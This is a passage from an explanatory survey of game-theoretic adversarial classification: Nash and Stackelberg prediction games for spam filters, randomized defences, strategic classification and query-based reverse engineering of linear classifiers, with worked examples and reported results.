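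The condition means that the learner must keep its weights small when the attacker can change the mail a lot. Roughly, this is because the attacker's best response to large weights is to alter messages heavily if the penalty for changing them is light, and the learner then needs a very different filter. Stronger regularization of the learner or a heavier penalty on the attacker's changes dampens these reactions. The right-hand side of the condition is larger when both players care most about the same few messages, so more damping is needed in that case.

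The theorem behind this condition also requires the two players' losses to have the same curvature. Those of logistic regression do, because the attacker's loss on a spam message is the mirror image of the learner's. The players can still weight messages differently and face different penalties for their own choices, but the model does not allow an arbitrary pair of goals, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction.

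An earlier version of the theorem, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), also gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow found a mistake in its proof. The proof split a matrix that records how each player's marginal costs respond to both players' moves into two parts. It showed that the eigenvalues of each part (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions) had positive real parts, and wrongly concluded that the same must be true of the sum. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has 1 as its only eigenvalue, and so does the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1), but their sum has eigenvalues of 12 and −8. The 2012 proof relies instead on positive definiteness, a stronger property that the sum of two matrices has whenever both matrices have it.

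### Tests on email

Brückner and colleagues used four collections of 75,496 to 169,612 emails each. One came from an email provider, another from public mailing lists with spam added, and a third from the team's own mailboxes. The fourth was a public benchmark from 2007. The researchers usually trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages.

They first checked whether two different algorithms, starting from random points, would reach the same equilibrium. The algorithms always did when the condition held, and also when the product of the two parameters was up to four times too small. With larger violations, some runs did not converge or moved towards different equilibria. The condition is therefore sufficient for a unique equilibrium but somewhat stricter than these data required.

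The next test compared Nash logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression, on unaltered mail and on mail that a simulated attacker had altered according to its equilibrium strategy. The table gives the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter blocks with the share of blocked messages that are spam. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Nash, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, altered mail |
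|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| 2007 benchmark | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter gives up some performance when there is no attack to perform better under attack, and this trade-off varies between datasets. On the provider's mail, it loses 0.033 if nobody attacks and gains 0.013 if the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy, so it helps on average only if such attacks occur more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing-list mail, the threshold is about 14%. These gains assume that the attacker behaves exactly as the model predicts.

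A more realistic test used actual mail that arrived after the training period. Brückner and colleagues divided the mail in each collection into 20 consecutive parts, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 and significantly worse in 5. A Nash version of the support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 times and lost twice.

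The comparison also included a worst-case classifier based on the method of Globerson and Roweis, designed to withstand the deletion of up to 25 words per spam message. It lost to Nash logistic regression 57 times and won 5. Against the ordinary support vector machine, which does not model an attacker, it lost 30 times and won 20. This supports the complaint that worst-case classifiers are too pessimistic, at least when the assumed attacker can only delete words, though spammers also add them.

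This evidence is stronger than results from a simulation because real spammers wrote the messages. But it doesn't establish that the Nash filters won by predicting how spammers would react. Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, and a classifier trained to tolerate altered messages may cope better with any kind of change. The Nash filters had only a slight advantage on the 2007 benchmark, which covers just a few months. Brückner and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test mail, which is consistent with either predicting spammers' reactions or tolerating change in general.

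The advantage also shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 emails, the largest size tested, so a large provider with millions of labelled messages would probably gain much less. Training took up to 150 times as long as with the ordinary method.

### A cost that the data do not reveal

A Nash filter needs a value for ρ_A, which sets how heavily the attacker is penalised for altering mail. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the newest mail available before deployment. They trained on messages drawn from the oldest 2,000 emails in each collection, tested parameter values on messages from the next 2,000, and compared the results with performance on all later mail.

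For any fixed ρ_A, the method gave a value of the learner's own parameter, ρ_L, that was close to the best one for future mail. But changing ρ_A made almost no difference to performance on the held-out messages, although the two parameters had a much stronger effect on later mail. Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ_A is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or some other knowledge about the senders, because even the newest training mail differed too much from what came afterwards. For their other experiments they fixed ρ_A at 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine, because those values had generally done best on the held-out mail.

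This result is awkward for the Nash approach, whose supposed advantage over a worst-case defence is that it accounts for the attacker's own costs. Here a single number represented those costs, and thousands of recent emails barely narrowed down its value.

### Choosing checks at random

The smooth losses in the Nash prediction game help explain why it has an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. Any reduction in the spam score benefits the attacker a little, so its best response changes gradually with the filter. A real filter either delivers a message or blocks it, so the spammer benefits only when the score falls below the threshold. Brückner and colleagues approximate this all-or-nothing loss with a smooth one because the all-or-nothing loss violates the conditions of their theorem. When outcomes are all-or-nothing, each player may always want to switch in response to the other,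 as the spammer did with the word "agenda".

Suppose a filter has time to check each message for only one of two tactics, A or B. If the filter checks for the tactic used, the attack is worth nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains 1 from using A or 0.5 from using B, and the provider loses the same amount. The provider loses 0.5 if the filter always checks for A, because the attacker will use B, and 1 if it always checks for B. Neither policy can be part of an equilibrium, because the provider would do better by switching once the attacker had adapted.

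Now let the filter check for A with probability p and for B otherwise. The attacker can expect 1 − p from A and 0.5p from B, which both equal 1/3 when p = 2/3. By checking for A two thirds of the time, the provider reduces its expected loss from 0.5 to 1/3. A strategy like this, which chooses between actions with fixed probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is also mixed, and uses the less valuable tactic, B, two thirds of the time, since the filter usually checks for A.

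The attacker may know the probabilities but must not learn which check a particular message will face. An attacker who knew this would use B when the filter was checking for A, and A when it was checking for B, and would gain 2/3 on average. The provider would then do better to check for A every time.

Repeated attempts can also defeat randomization. Suppose the attacker needs to deliver only one copy of a malicious file with tactic A, and the filter draws a new check for each copy. If the attacker sends five copies, the probability that at least one gets through is about 87%. The provider could prevent this by drawing only once per sender, as long as the attacker cannot easily pose as several senders.

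Randomizing also has no benefit when the learner can stop both attacks without blocking too much legitimate mail. In the two-word example, the filter that blocks all four forms does better than any random mixture. Occasionally letting the plain advertisement and its partly disguised versions through would save some of the 2,000 legitimate messages, but it would admit more than seven times as much spam.

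### Random thresholds

False alarms usually make it impractical to block everything. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) use a simple model to work out how best to handle this problem. The defender faces either an attacker or an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution. The attacker receives a reward for each attack and keeps it even if the defender later detects the attack. Detection brings the attacker a fixed penalty and the defender an equal gain, while each false alarm brings the defender a fixed penalty. The defender can use any classifier, including a random mixture of classifiers.

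As an example of equilibrium, suppose that one in five apps in an app store is malicious. A malicious app can exploit its users at four levels of intensity, earning 1, 2, 3 or 4 before the store acts. If the store detects it, the app loses 4 in future earnings. Honest apps can look the same as malicious ones at any level, and the store loses 2.5 for each false alarm.

| Level and reward | Share of honest apps | Share of malicious apps | Chance of being flagged | Attacker's expected payoff |
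|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 3 | 15% | 37.5% | 25% | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 12.5% | 50% | 2 |

The store flags nothing half the time, only level 4 a quarter of the time, and levels 3 and 4 the remaining quarter. The attacker can then expect 2 from any of the top three levels. Including false alarms, the store loses 2.625 per malicious app. Under its best fixed rule, which flags only level 4, attackers would move to level 3 and the store would lose 3.5.

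Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender can do equally well using only classifiers of this type, which flag every input whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold. With n possible inputs there are 2^n classifiers but at most n + 1 of this type, which makes the problem much smaller. Except at the ends of the range, the defender chooses each threshold with a probability equal to the difference between its reward and the next lower reward, divided by the penalty for detection. In the example, this is 1/4. The attacker imitates ordinary users wherever detection is uncertain, so malicious apps, like honest ones, are three times as common at level 3 as at level 4.

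The attacker cannot affect how many honest users the defender wrongly flags, so adding the defender's loss from false alarms to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's choices. It makes the game zero-sum and leaves the equilibrium strategies the same. A zero-sum analysis therefore still works when the defender sometimes blocks legitimate mail, which was the clearest reason for saying that spam is not a zero-sum game. The defender's equilibrium strategy is also a worst-case defence, so it protects the store in the example even if attackers behave irrationally.

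The worst-case defence in this model still depends on what the attacker wants, because the thresholds apply to the attacker's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the equilibrium strategies stay the same even if an attack harms the defender more or less than it benefits the attacker. Flagging the attack afterwards cannot undo the harm, so the size of the harm does not affect what the defender should flag. But when harm and reward differ, the strategy loses its worst-case guarantee, because the most harmful attack may not be the most rewarding for the attacker.

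Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary spam filtering doesn't fit their model, because a spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter blocks. They consider the model more suitable for fake news and malicious apps, which do harm before anyone detects them. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, remove this limitation by letting the payoffs from detected and undetected attacks vary freely from one attack to another. They assume that the attacker gains what the defender loses, or a fixed fraction of it, as when a bank must reimburse the victims of fraud. In equilibrium, both sides again randomise, and the defender's strategy is again a worst-case defence.

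### Random choice between neural networks

Researchers have made a similar case for randomizing neural networks that recognize images, which attackers can fool by changing pixels in ways people cannot see. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model the problem as a zero-sum game with infinitely many strategies. They prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium if neither side randomizes, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one performs better.

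They also tested a randomized classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their attack was adapted to the defence and repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. Under this attack, the randomized classifier labelled 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a single network on attacked images.

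*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points out that the theoretical result of Pinot and colleagues concerns "regularized adversaries", who are penalized for the changes they make. These differ from attackers who can make any change up to a certain size without penalty. The paper examines whether an equilibrium always exists when both sides may randomize, and develops ways to train a mixture of several classifiers.

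A mixture can help only if its members fail on different changes. If one change to an image fools the first of two networks and another fools the second, choosing between the networks by coin toss halves the attacker's success rate, but it doesn't help if a single permitted change fools both. A strong attacker will look for such a change, so testing the mixture only against attacks on one network at a time would make it look safer than it is. The 55% figure is more credible because it comes from an attack adapted to the defence, but it is still only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under the best possible attack. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* notes that most defences proposed up to then had either failed against new attacks or required too much computation.

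## Committing first: Stackelberg prediction games

The Nash prediction game assumes that a spammer writes its messages without any information about the filter. In practice, a spammer can open an account with the provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. The filter stays fixed during these tests, so the provider has in effect moved first and let the spammer see its move. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore models the interaction as a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the attacker as follower.

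When the learner commits first, the model no longer needs the Nash approach's assumptions that the attacker doesn't know the filter and that the game has a unique equilibrium, because the attacker reacts to a filter it can see rather than to a guess about one. But the attacker must still choose the reaction that minimizes its own loss, and Rios Insua and colleagues point out that the learner must know the attacker's losses and options perfectly.

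### A problem inside a problem

The learner has to solve

minimize over w [ maximum over Ẋ in R(w) of L(w, Ẋ) ]

where R(w) is the set of the attacker's best responses to a filter with weights w. The formula resembles the minimax problem, but here the maximum covers only the altered messages that the attacker would want to send, rather than everything it could send. It matters only when the attacker has several equally good responses, in which case the learner prepares for the most harmful one. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) calls this the pessimistic solution. The optimistic alternative assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the learner's favour.

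This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization problem sits inside another. To evaluate one candidate filter, the learner must first solve the attacker's problem for that filter. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on what the attacker can change. For example, a spammer can't delete a word that isn't there, so its best response stops changing once the word is gone. This puts a kink in the learner's loss, where methods that follow the slope downhill can fail. General-purpose methods replace the attacker's problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy. According to Brückner and Scheffer, these methods do not always converge even to a local optimum, and they work only on small problems.

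Brückner and Scheffer avoid the difficulty by dropping the limits. They assume that features can take any value, that altering a message costs the attacker the squared distance between the old and new features, and that the attacker's loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the filter's score. They prove that the best response then shifts each message along the filter's weight vector:

ẋ_i = x_i + τ_i × w

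The number τ_i is negative if the attacker wants a lower score. The shift is parallel to the weight vector because any movement at right angles to it would add to the squared distance without affecting the score. For example, suppose a filter gives two features the weights 3 and 4, and a spammer wants to lower a message's score by 5. Reducing the features by 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to their weights, achieves this with a squared distance of 1. Changing only the second feature would require a reduction of 1.25, which is a squared distance of about 1.56.

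The size of the shift balances the benefit of a lower score against the cost of the change:

τ_i = −(n × a_i / ρ_A) × (slope of the attacker's loss at the score w·x_i + τ_i‖w‖²)

As in the Nash prediction game, n is the number of messages, a_i is the importance of message i to the attacker, and ρ_A is the weight on its cost of altering mail. For the logistic loss, this is the same response as in that game. But there each player takes the other's choice as fixed, while a leader can substitute the response into its own loss:

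minimize Σ c_i × ℓ(w·x_i + τ_i‖w‖², y_i) + ρ_L × ½‖w‖²

Here ℓ is the learner's loss on one message, and each τ_i must satisfy the equation above. The problem now has a single level, with one extra unknown per message. Unlike training on fixed data, it also accounts for how larger weights let the attacker change the score more for the same effort. The problem is still not convex, so standard software can find a local optimum but cannot guarantee a global one.

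### What the attacker minimizes

Different assumptions about the attacker's loss lead to different classifiers, some of which already existed under other names. The simplest assumption is that the attacker's loss equals the score, so its slope is the same everywhere. If all messages matter equally, every score then falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_A.

If κ is 0.2, spam must score at least 1.2 before the attack, instead of 1, to have no loss under a support vector machine. Legitimate mail can score as high as −0.8 instead of −1. Brückner and Scheffer show that the resulting method is equivalent to the existing support vector machine with uneven margins. If the attacker's penalty for altering mail is very large, κ is close to zero and the method reduces to the ordinary support vector machine.

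A second possibility is that the attacker gains whatever the learner loses. The theorem does not apply here, because the attacker's loss is the negative of the learner's, and the two cannot both be bowl-shaped unless they are straight lines. But the learner only has to train on the worst version of each message, because the attacker always picks the permitted change that harms the learner most. With the usual loss of a support vector machine, this gives another existing method, the support vector machine for invariances.

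The logistic loss, which the Nash prediction game also uses, gives a more plausible attacker who mainly alters spam. When Brückner and Scheffer set ρ_A to 4, this attacker added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for legitimate mail. When they set ρ_A to 1,024, it added and deleted less than one word per spam message on average and did not change legitimate mail.

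### One data point

The advantage of anticipating the attacker is easiest to see when both sides use squared loss. The learner predicts a number rather than a label, and the attacker wants the prediction to be close to a target of its own. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, give the example of people who alter the information they report to a health insurer to lower their premiums.

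Suppose there is one data point with a feature of 2 and a true value of 2. The learner multiplies the feature by a weight w to get its prediction. The attacker wants a prediction of 0, and the weight on its manipulation cost is 4. It therefore chooses the altered feature x̂ that minimizes

(w × x̂ − 0)² + 4 × (x̂ − 2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x̂ = 8/(w² + 4). A learner that ignores the attacker picks a weight of 1, which fits the original data perfectly. The attacker then moves the feature to 1.6, so the prediction is also 1.6. A learner that anticipates the attacker picks a weight of 2, so the attacker moves the feature to 1 and the prediction is exactly 2.

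Raising the weight above 2 would be a mistake. With a weight of 3, the attacker moves the feature to about 0.62 and the prediction falls to 1.85. A larger weight makes what remains of the feature count for more, but it also gives the attacker more to gain from reducing it, and above 2 the second effect is larger.

In this example, a learner that simply retrained on each altered feature would also approach a weight of 2, though slowly. Commitment makes a bigger difference if the true value is 3. The prediction can never exceed 2 after the attacker reacts, so the best a leader can do is to choose a weight of 2 and accept an error of 1. A learner that keeps retraining does not stop there:

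| Round | Weight fitted to the latest feature | Feature after the attacker reacts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 16.16 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

In each round, the learner picks the weight that would give a prediction of 3 if the feature stayed where it was. The feature then shrinks further, and the prediction eventually falls towards zero.

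A learner that anticipates the attacker can do worse than one that ignores the attacker if it misjudges how the attacker will respond. In the original example, where the true value is 2, a learner that commits to a weight of 2 predicts 4 if nobody alters the feature. It does better than the learner that ignores the attacker only if the true weight on the manipulation cost is between 2 and about 5.5. Below that range the attacker changes the feature more than the learner expected, and above it the attacker changes it too little. The range is fairly narrow, given that Brückner and his co-authors could barely estimate this weight from thousands of emails in the Nash version of the game.

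### Tests on email

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on the four email collections used for the Nash prediction game, again comparing each pair of methods 80 times on later mail. The table shows how often the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss for the attacker did significantly better or worse than each alternative.

| Alternative | Stackelberg filter better | Stackelberg filter worse |
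|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 48 | 9 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 30 | 18 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 23 | 10 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

The Stackelberg filter clearly improved on methods that ignore the attacker, but it performed much like the Nash filter, with no significant difference in 50 of their 80 comparisons. The Nash filter was arguably the safer choice, since it beat both ordinary methods 72 times and never lost to either.

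Who moves first may still matter. The experiment could not have measured the effect, because the senders of the test mail had never seen any of these filters. Measuring a leader's advantage would require deploying the filter and waiting for spammers to probe it.

Much of the Stackelberg filters' improvement may come from a crude allowance for lower scores rather than from predicting how a spammer will rewrite each message. All the filters used a logistic loss for the learner, so the version with the linear loss differs from ordinary logistic regression only in that it lowers every score by the same amount, κ, before computing the loss. It still beat logistic regression 48 times and lost 6 times.

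As with the Nash filters, the advantage over ordinary methods was small on the 2007 benchmark and shrank as the training set grew, while the extra computing time increased. The linear version was the fastest of the game-theoretic methods.

### Finding the best commitment exactly

A local optimum is an awkward basis for security, since a better commitment may exist and the learner has no way of knowing. Researchers have removed this problem for the version with squared loss. After the attacker's best response, the prediction for a data point is

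(w·x + α × z) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

Here z is the attacker's target and γ scales its manipulation cost. The prediction is a weighted average of the learner's prediction on honest data and z, and the share of z grows with the size of the learner's weights. In the one-point example, a weight of 2 makes α equal to 1, so the prediction is halfway between 4 and 0.

Bishop and colleagues used this formula in 2020 to find the best solution overall. Their method repeatedly halves the range that could contain the smallest achievable loss. Each step requires solving a semidefinite programme, a type of optimization problem over matrices that computers can solve reliably but slowly. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that this method solved about 30 such programmes in each of their tests. They showed that one is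 enough, and that it reduces to a second-order cone programme, a simpler type of problem. Their method was up to 20,000 times faster.

This method still requires an expensive decomposition of a matrix whose size grows with the number of features. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues avoids it with a change of variables:

w̃ = 2w / (√γ × (1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1) / (α + 1)

The squares of the new variables add up to 1, so every choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere. In the one-point example, the sphere is a circle. A weight of 0 corresponds to the lowest point, (0, −1), a weight of 1 to (0.8, −0.6), and a weight of 2 to (1, 0). Very large weights correspond to points close to the top, (0, 1). The prediction is twice the first coordinate, so the learner only has to find the rightmost point of the circle, which corresponds to a weight of 2.

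With more data, the learner minimizes an ordinary sum of squared errors over the sphere. The sphere isn't a convex set, but mathematicians have studied such problems for decades and know how to find the global solution. For a given accuracy, the running time is roughly proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the data, which suits text because most words are absent from most messages.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a solver that alternates between solving a set of linear equations and moving the result back onto the sphere. The equations have the same coefficients every time, so the program does most of the computation once, at the start. On very sparse artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, the solver took 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the fastest earlier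 solver and 342 seconds for the second-order cone programme. With 90,000 examples, however, it took 9.0 seconds and the earlier solver took 2.8.

Speed is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to using the squared-loss game, but it is less clear that the game fits the problem. An attacker with squared loss wants the prediction to match its target exactly, and loses as much when the prediction is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. This may describe someone reporting a plausible income, but a spammer only needs the score to fall below a threshold. The tests also used simulated attackers, on data such as wine quality, buildings and insurance, so they measure how well the solvers work rather than how people react.

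### One attacker, many filters

Spammers usually send the same message to customers of many providers. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu et al., 2018) models this situation with several learners who commit at the same time and one attacker who sees all their models and chooses a single attack against them. The learners are in a Nash equilibrium with each other and jointly lead a Stackelberg game against the attacker. The learners all use linear regression with squared loss.

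The exact game is intractable, so Tong and colleagues replace each learner's loss with an upper bound. The resulting game has a single equilibrium, in which all n learners choose the same weights, θ. Each can find them without communicating with the others, by minimizing

‖Xθ − y‖² + [β(n + 1) / (2λ²)] × ‖z − y‖² × (θ·θ)²

The first term is the ordinary squared error on unaltered data. The second penalizes large weights. This penalty increases with β, the probability that the attacker has altered an input, and with the distance between the attacker's targets z and the true values y. It decreases with λ, the weight on the attacker's manipulation cost. In this approximation, the learner's knowledge of the attacker affects only the strength of the penalty. Tong and colleagues found that the method withstood attacks much better than ordinary regularized regression.

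The approximation can also leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the attacker. In the one-point example, with one learner and an attacker who alters every input, the formula gives a weight of about 0.91. The attacker then lowers the prediction to about 1.5, compared with 1.6 when the learner ignores the attacker. The best commitment in that example was to raise the weight, but a penalty on large weights can only lower it. A single noise-free data point is an extreme case, though, because large weights usually also risk overfitting.

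Tong and colleagues assume that the learners know β, λ and the attacker's targets, which they admit is a strong assumption. They advise learners who are unsure to overestimate the attacker by assuming frequent attacks, easy manipulation and exaggerated targets. They show that their method is equivalent to a worst-case defence against a limited disturbance of the data, and that these exaggerations increase the disturbance the defence can withstand.

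### Ties and non-linear filters

In Brückner and Scheffer's theorem, the attacker has a single best response, expressed in terms of features. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, consider this unrealistic. In their model, the attacker controls the probability that each word appears in its messages, and a smooth function approximates the choice to include or omit a word. The attacker may have several best responses, and the learner prepares for the one that harms it most. The attacker's loss need not be convex.

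Benfield and colleagues report that their model predicts future data significantly better than the 2011 model in tests on spam and fake reviews. Their spam collection contained 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007. It isn't clear that the improvement comes from handling ties. They prove that ties exist by constructing two settings of the attacker's controls that produce the same message, so the attacker's choice between them makes no difference to the learner. The attacker's objective also has no penalty for changing the original message. Under this objective, the ideal spam message would include every word that makes it look legitimate and none that makes it look like spam, even if it could no longer sell anything.

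Their algorithm searches for points that satisfy the conditions any local optimum must meet, so it lacks the guarantee of a global solution available in the squared-loss game. Their worked example still uses a logistic regression classifier with a linear score.

The method relies on linear scores because of the theorem. With a linear filter, the same direction lowers the score with the least change for every message, so a single number describes each response. With a curved decision boundary, the best direction depends on where the message starts and may change as the message moves. Brückner and Scheffer extend their method to some non-linear filters with kernels, which measure the similarity between messages and in effect map them into a new set of features where the filter is linear. The attacker's penalty for changing a message then depends on distances between these new features, which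 may have little to do with how hard it is to rewrite an advertisement. The shifted point may also not correspond to any real message, in which case the theorem's assumptions fail. Their experiments used only linear kernels.

The exact solvers for squared loss also require a linear predictor, and Wei and colleagues leave highly non-linear predictors and other losses to future work. So we can't use the theorem or these solvers to find the best commitment for a neural network. The usual substitute is to train the network against a simulated attacker.

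### Who leads

The assumption that the learner leads is open to dispute. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) let the attacker move first, and the learner then adjusts the settings of a classifier already in place.

One of their examples is a detector for malware that sends spam from infected computers. The detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. Suppose that 5% of honest computers send more than 40 and the operator cannot accept a higher false alarm rate. The attacker will then make each infected computer send 40 emails a day. Sending more would trigger the alarm, sending fewer would earn less, and the operator cannot lower the threshold, so neither side has a reason to change.

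Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use such equilibria to choose a classifier's features. A feature that separates spam from legitimate mail well today may be easy to disguise, so they compare features by how well the classifier performs once the attacker has adapted. If no combination performs well enough at equilibrium, the learner has to look for new features or make the existing ones harder to disguise.

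In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of moves depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by tailoring their messages to it, so the learner leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, most of their messages will face a filter that has already adapted to them. Spammers then do best by choosing messages based on how the filter will respond, so they lead. Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who leads would have to disclose its future behaviour before the learner commits to a model, but a filter that constantly retrains can learn the attacker's move from the first messages that arrive.

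Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, even if neither side knows the other's loss function. A slow learner can make small random changes to its model, wait for the opponent to settle, measure its own loss, and move in the direction that reduced it. This requires many deployments and an opponent that reacts consistently.

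Leading helps the learner in the first section's example of a lenient and a strict filter, where the provider loses 6 if it leads and 10 if the spammer does. But Zrnic and colleagues find cases in which both sides are better off when the learner follows. In one, a learner uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and the people can shift their features by up to a distance B to get higher predictions. The table gives the results for B = 2, with the overall strength of the true relationship set to 1.

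| | Learner leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance by which people shift their features | 2 | 1 |
| Learner's weights, as a share of the true ones | 20% | 50% |
| Learner's extra loss from manipulation | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| People's average gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When the learner leads, people treat its weights as given and shift their features as far as they can. The learner expects this and gives the features little weight. When people lead, they know the learner will rely less on their features if they manipulate them more, so they shift them less, and both sides gain. If people can shift their features by no more than 1, they have no reason to limit themselves further, and it makes no difference who leads. For a similar model with logistic regression, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when people lead, and find that both do strictly better in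 some simulations.

This result depends on treating the people as a single player. One spammer among thousands has almost no influence on the next version of a filter, so that spammer would gain by manipulating as much as possible while the others held back. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares, then returned once prices had risen. Those drivers led, but they had to coordinate to do so. Independent spammers facing a filter that retrains quickly may end up closer to the endless cycle of replies than to either equilibrium.

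### When the followers are ordinary applicants

Followers in these games need not be criminals. Hardt and colleagues (2016), among others, study a closely related problem called strategic classification, in which people adapt to a decision rule to get a good outcome for themselves. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, a bank leads by adopting a rule for lending based on credit scores, and applicants follow by signing up for many credit cards to raise their scores easily. The same structure appears in performative prediction, the more general study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict.

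The mathematics is much the same as for spam, but the burden falls on different people. In the spam models, legitimate senders hardly change their messages, but creditworthy loan applicants have as much reason to improve their scores as anyone else. Zrnic and colleagues cite earlier research that found the equilibrium with the decision-maker as leader can place a burden on society.

For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose natural score is at least 600. A loan is worth 5 to an applicant, and raising a score by 10 points costs 1, so nobody will pay to raise a score by more than 50 points. If the bank sets the cut-off at 600, applicants with natural scores as low as 550 will get loans. If it sets the cut-off at 650, only applicants with natural scores of 600 or more will reach it, so the bank will lend to exactly the people it wants.

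The bank loses nothing to manipulation at this cut-off, but an applicant with a natural score of 610 has to spend 4 to get a loan worth 5 that the bank wanted to offer anyway. An applicant with a natural score of 620 who doesn't know about the trick, or refuses to use it, gets no loan.

A bank may be able to avoid some of this waste by changing the cost of manipulation instead of the cut-off. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest that a lender could use their model to predict the effect of checking applicants' claims to own a home. Checking makes lying more expensive and adds little burden for honest homeowners. If every 10 points of false improvement cost 5 instead of 1, nobody would pay for more than 10 points, and the bank could lower its cut-off from 650 to 610.

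## Reverse engineering a classifier by querying it

A spammer who sends a test message to its own account is making a membership query, which reveals only the label the classifier assigns. Lowd and Meek worked out how many queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier while changing its message little more than it would if it knew the classifier exactly. Their result shows how reasonable it is for a Stackelberg model to assume that the follower knows the classifier.

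### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. It may query any input it likes, and the classifier stays the same throughout. It also has a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse input x serves it than its ideal input, xᵃ. For a spammer, xᵃ is the message with the best sales pitch, and a simple cost function adds up the changes:

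a(x) = Σ a_i × |x_i − xᵃ_i|

Here a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would probably cost a spammer more than removing most other words.

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any input that gets through:

MAC = min a(x), over all x that the classifier accepts

Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if an attacker can always find an input with the minimal cost using polynomially many queries. The number of queries may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting inputs. The set is ACRE k-learnable if the attacker can always get within a factor k of the minimal cost under the same limit. For a classifier with n = 1,000 features, a method that needs n² queries would make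 a million, while one that needs 2ⁿ would make a number of queries with 302 digits.

ACRE differs from the usual theories of learning in what counts as success. In the standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, a learner sees random examples and must correctly label most new examples from the same distribution. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, but it still aims to learn the whole boundary between the classes. An ACRE attacker needs to find only one good input, and the definition involves no distribution over inputs. The attacker can succeed without knowing how the classifier labels almost all other inputs. If its cost function gives every input the same value, it needs no queries, because the accepted input it started with is already optimal.

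### Features that vary continuously

Linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes filters, compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Lowd and Meek show that when features can take any value, an attacker can get as close as it likes to the minimal cost with polynomially many queries.

The attacker takes the blocked input and changes its features one by one to match the accepted input. At some point the label flips, so the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most n queries. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval in which the label flips to find an input almost exactly on the boundary. Twenty halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about a million.

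From there the attacker moves the first feature by one unit and measures how far each of the other features has to move to bring the input back to the boundary. If a feature has to move only half a unit, its weight is twice as large as the first one's. The attacker can use this method to estimate all the weights that matter.

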